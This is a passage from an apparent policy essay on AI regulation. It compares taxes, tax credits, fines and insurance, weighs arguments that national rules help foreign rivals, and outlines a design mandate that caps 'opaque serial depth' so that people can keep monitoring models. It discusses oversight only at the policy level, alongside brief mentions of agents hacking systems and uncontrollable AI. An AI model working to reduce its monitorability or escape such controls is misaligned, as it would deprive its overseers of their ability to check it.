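A tax doesn't depend on the courts. In this example, a tax equal to the harm the company does not pay for would be $36 million on the agent and $3.6 million on the tool, and profits would be the same as under full insurance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes can change behavior without technical requirements for AI systems. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority when other bills might need 60 votes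 in the Senate. The revenue could pay for inspectors.

Finding something to tax is difficult. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, which is easy to measure. But a $10 million electricity tax on both products would not change the agent's lead. A tax on payments that an AI makes without human approval would be better targeted, though companies might avoid it by having someone approve 200 payments with one click. Faivre and Cen also warn that activity may move to countries with lower taxes, and see taxation as a complement to other rules.

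A tax credit avoids the last problem. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose one for safety research, and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They think American politicians will reject rules that seem to handicap American companies, whereas a credit makes safety work profitable without making other work unprofitable. The research credit could pay for finding a cheaper safe design, but it would not compensate a company for the business it loses by selling one. The customer incentives could make up for that loss, but in the example they would have to be worth more than $26.4 million a year to the company, and taxpayers would bear the cost.

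How well a fine deters violations depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. If a developer can save $20 million by skipping a required test, a $1.5 billion fine deters it even if regulators catch only one violation in 70. A $1 million fine does not deter it even if they catch every violation, although bad publicity might. Fines can also apply to accidents. In Tsoy's model, with the same assumptions as before, doubling the cost of accidents leads firms that do the extra safety training themselves to use about 41 percent more safety data. But after a catastrophe, a company may be unable to pay a fine, just as it may be unable to pay damages in a lawsuit.

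Insurance therefore suits rare disasters that would bankrupt a company, taxes suit frequent activities that officials can count, and fines suit clear duties that inspectors can check. None guarantees a safe design. If the agent earned more than $106 million before damages, the company would pay the full premium or tax and keep selling the agent. That may be the right outcome if the harm estimate is accurate, but it would be a serious mistake if the estimate left out a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

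### Do national rules help foreign rivals?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it handicaps the country that adopts it. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, quotes David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". This argument is strongest against rules that require uncompetitive designs. If American companies could sell only tools, many customers would buy foreign agents. The world might then have as many agents as before, but with less American influence over how they work.

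Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up safety rules to win an AI race makes sense only under three assumptions: that the extra speed creates a lasting lead, that safety rules greatly slow innovation, and that getting ahead without them makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a lead gained through deregulation would not last. Environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and, in Abiri's view, helped create Tesla and BYD. A country without safety rules also exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

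If a lead lasts only a few months, deregulation brings little lasting gain, but a rule that delays a country's developers by a few months could also end that lead. Abiri answers this with the second assumption, that good rules cause little delay. This is plausible for most current AI rules, since a company with billions in revenue can write a framework and hire an auditor without falling far behind. It is much less plausible for a rule that bans agents or requires ten times as much computation. Carmakers could meet environmental standards and still sell cars that people wanted, but a tool-only law would forbid the product that many AI customers want most.

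The security argument is stronger. Some harms fall mainly on the country that uses a system, as when an agent breaks into a local hospital's computers. A country can reduce those harms whatever its rivals do, but it needs an agreement with other countries to protect itself from a catastrophe that begins abroad and spreads everywhere.

A law can also apply to products rather than companies, as the AI Act does. In the earlier example of two developers, the one that adopts the safe design alone loses 30 in business and ends up 25 worse off overall. If 60 percent of the contested business is in a country where its rival must also use the safe design, it loses only 12 in business and ends up 7 worse off. The objection weakens as the law covers a larger market, but some people would still download unsafe foreign models or use them over the internet.

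### What a design mandate would need

A design mandate would first need a requirement that an inspector can check, such as a limit on opaque serial depth or a list of actions that always need human approval. Requiring only "acceptable risk" leaves the choice of design to the developer. Someone would also have to revise the requirement as designs change, so that it doesn't ban a harmless new architecture or miss a dangerous one.

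The inspector would need the power to refuse permission before release. The AI Office can order a recall, which works for a model on the developer's own servers but not for weights that thousands of people have copied. The state laws make developers publish information, report incidents and, in California, follow their own frameworks, but no state official has to approve a model before its release. The auditors in the White House Accord can't block a release either. For hacking tests and other risky experiments, the inspector would have to check the system before the developer runs it.

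Penalties would have to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier example, latent reasoning would save a developer $4.5 billion a year if it were ten times as efficient. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would be too small to deter that developer, so the AI Office would have to rely on its power to take the model off the market. If latent reasoning were only 1.1 times as efficient, it would save about $450 million a year, and the fine could be enough.

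The EU would probably need the fewest new institutions to take the first step, because its AI Office already receives Model Reports and can order recalls. The EU could require every report to state the model's opaque serial depth and an independent evaluator to confirm it. It could then amend its rules to treat any model above a set depth as unacceptable unless the developer proved that people could monitor it equally well by other means. Developers that stay near today's depths would lose almost nothing, so the limit would be easiest to introduce before any of them has built a product that depends on exceeding it.
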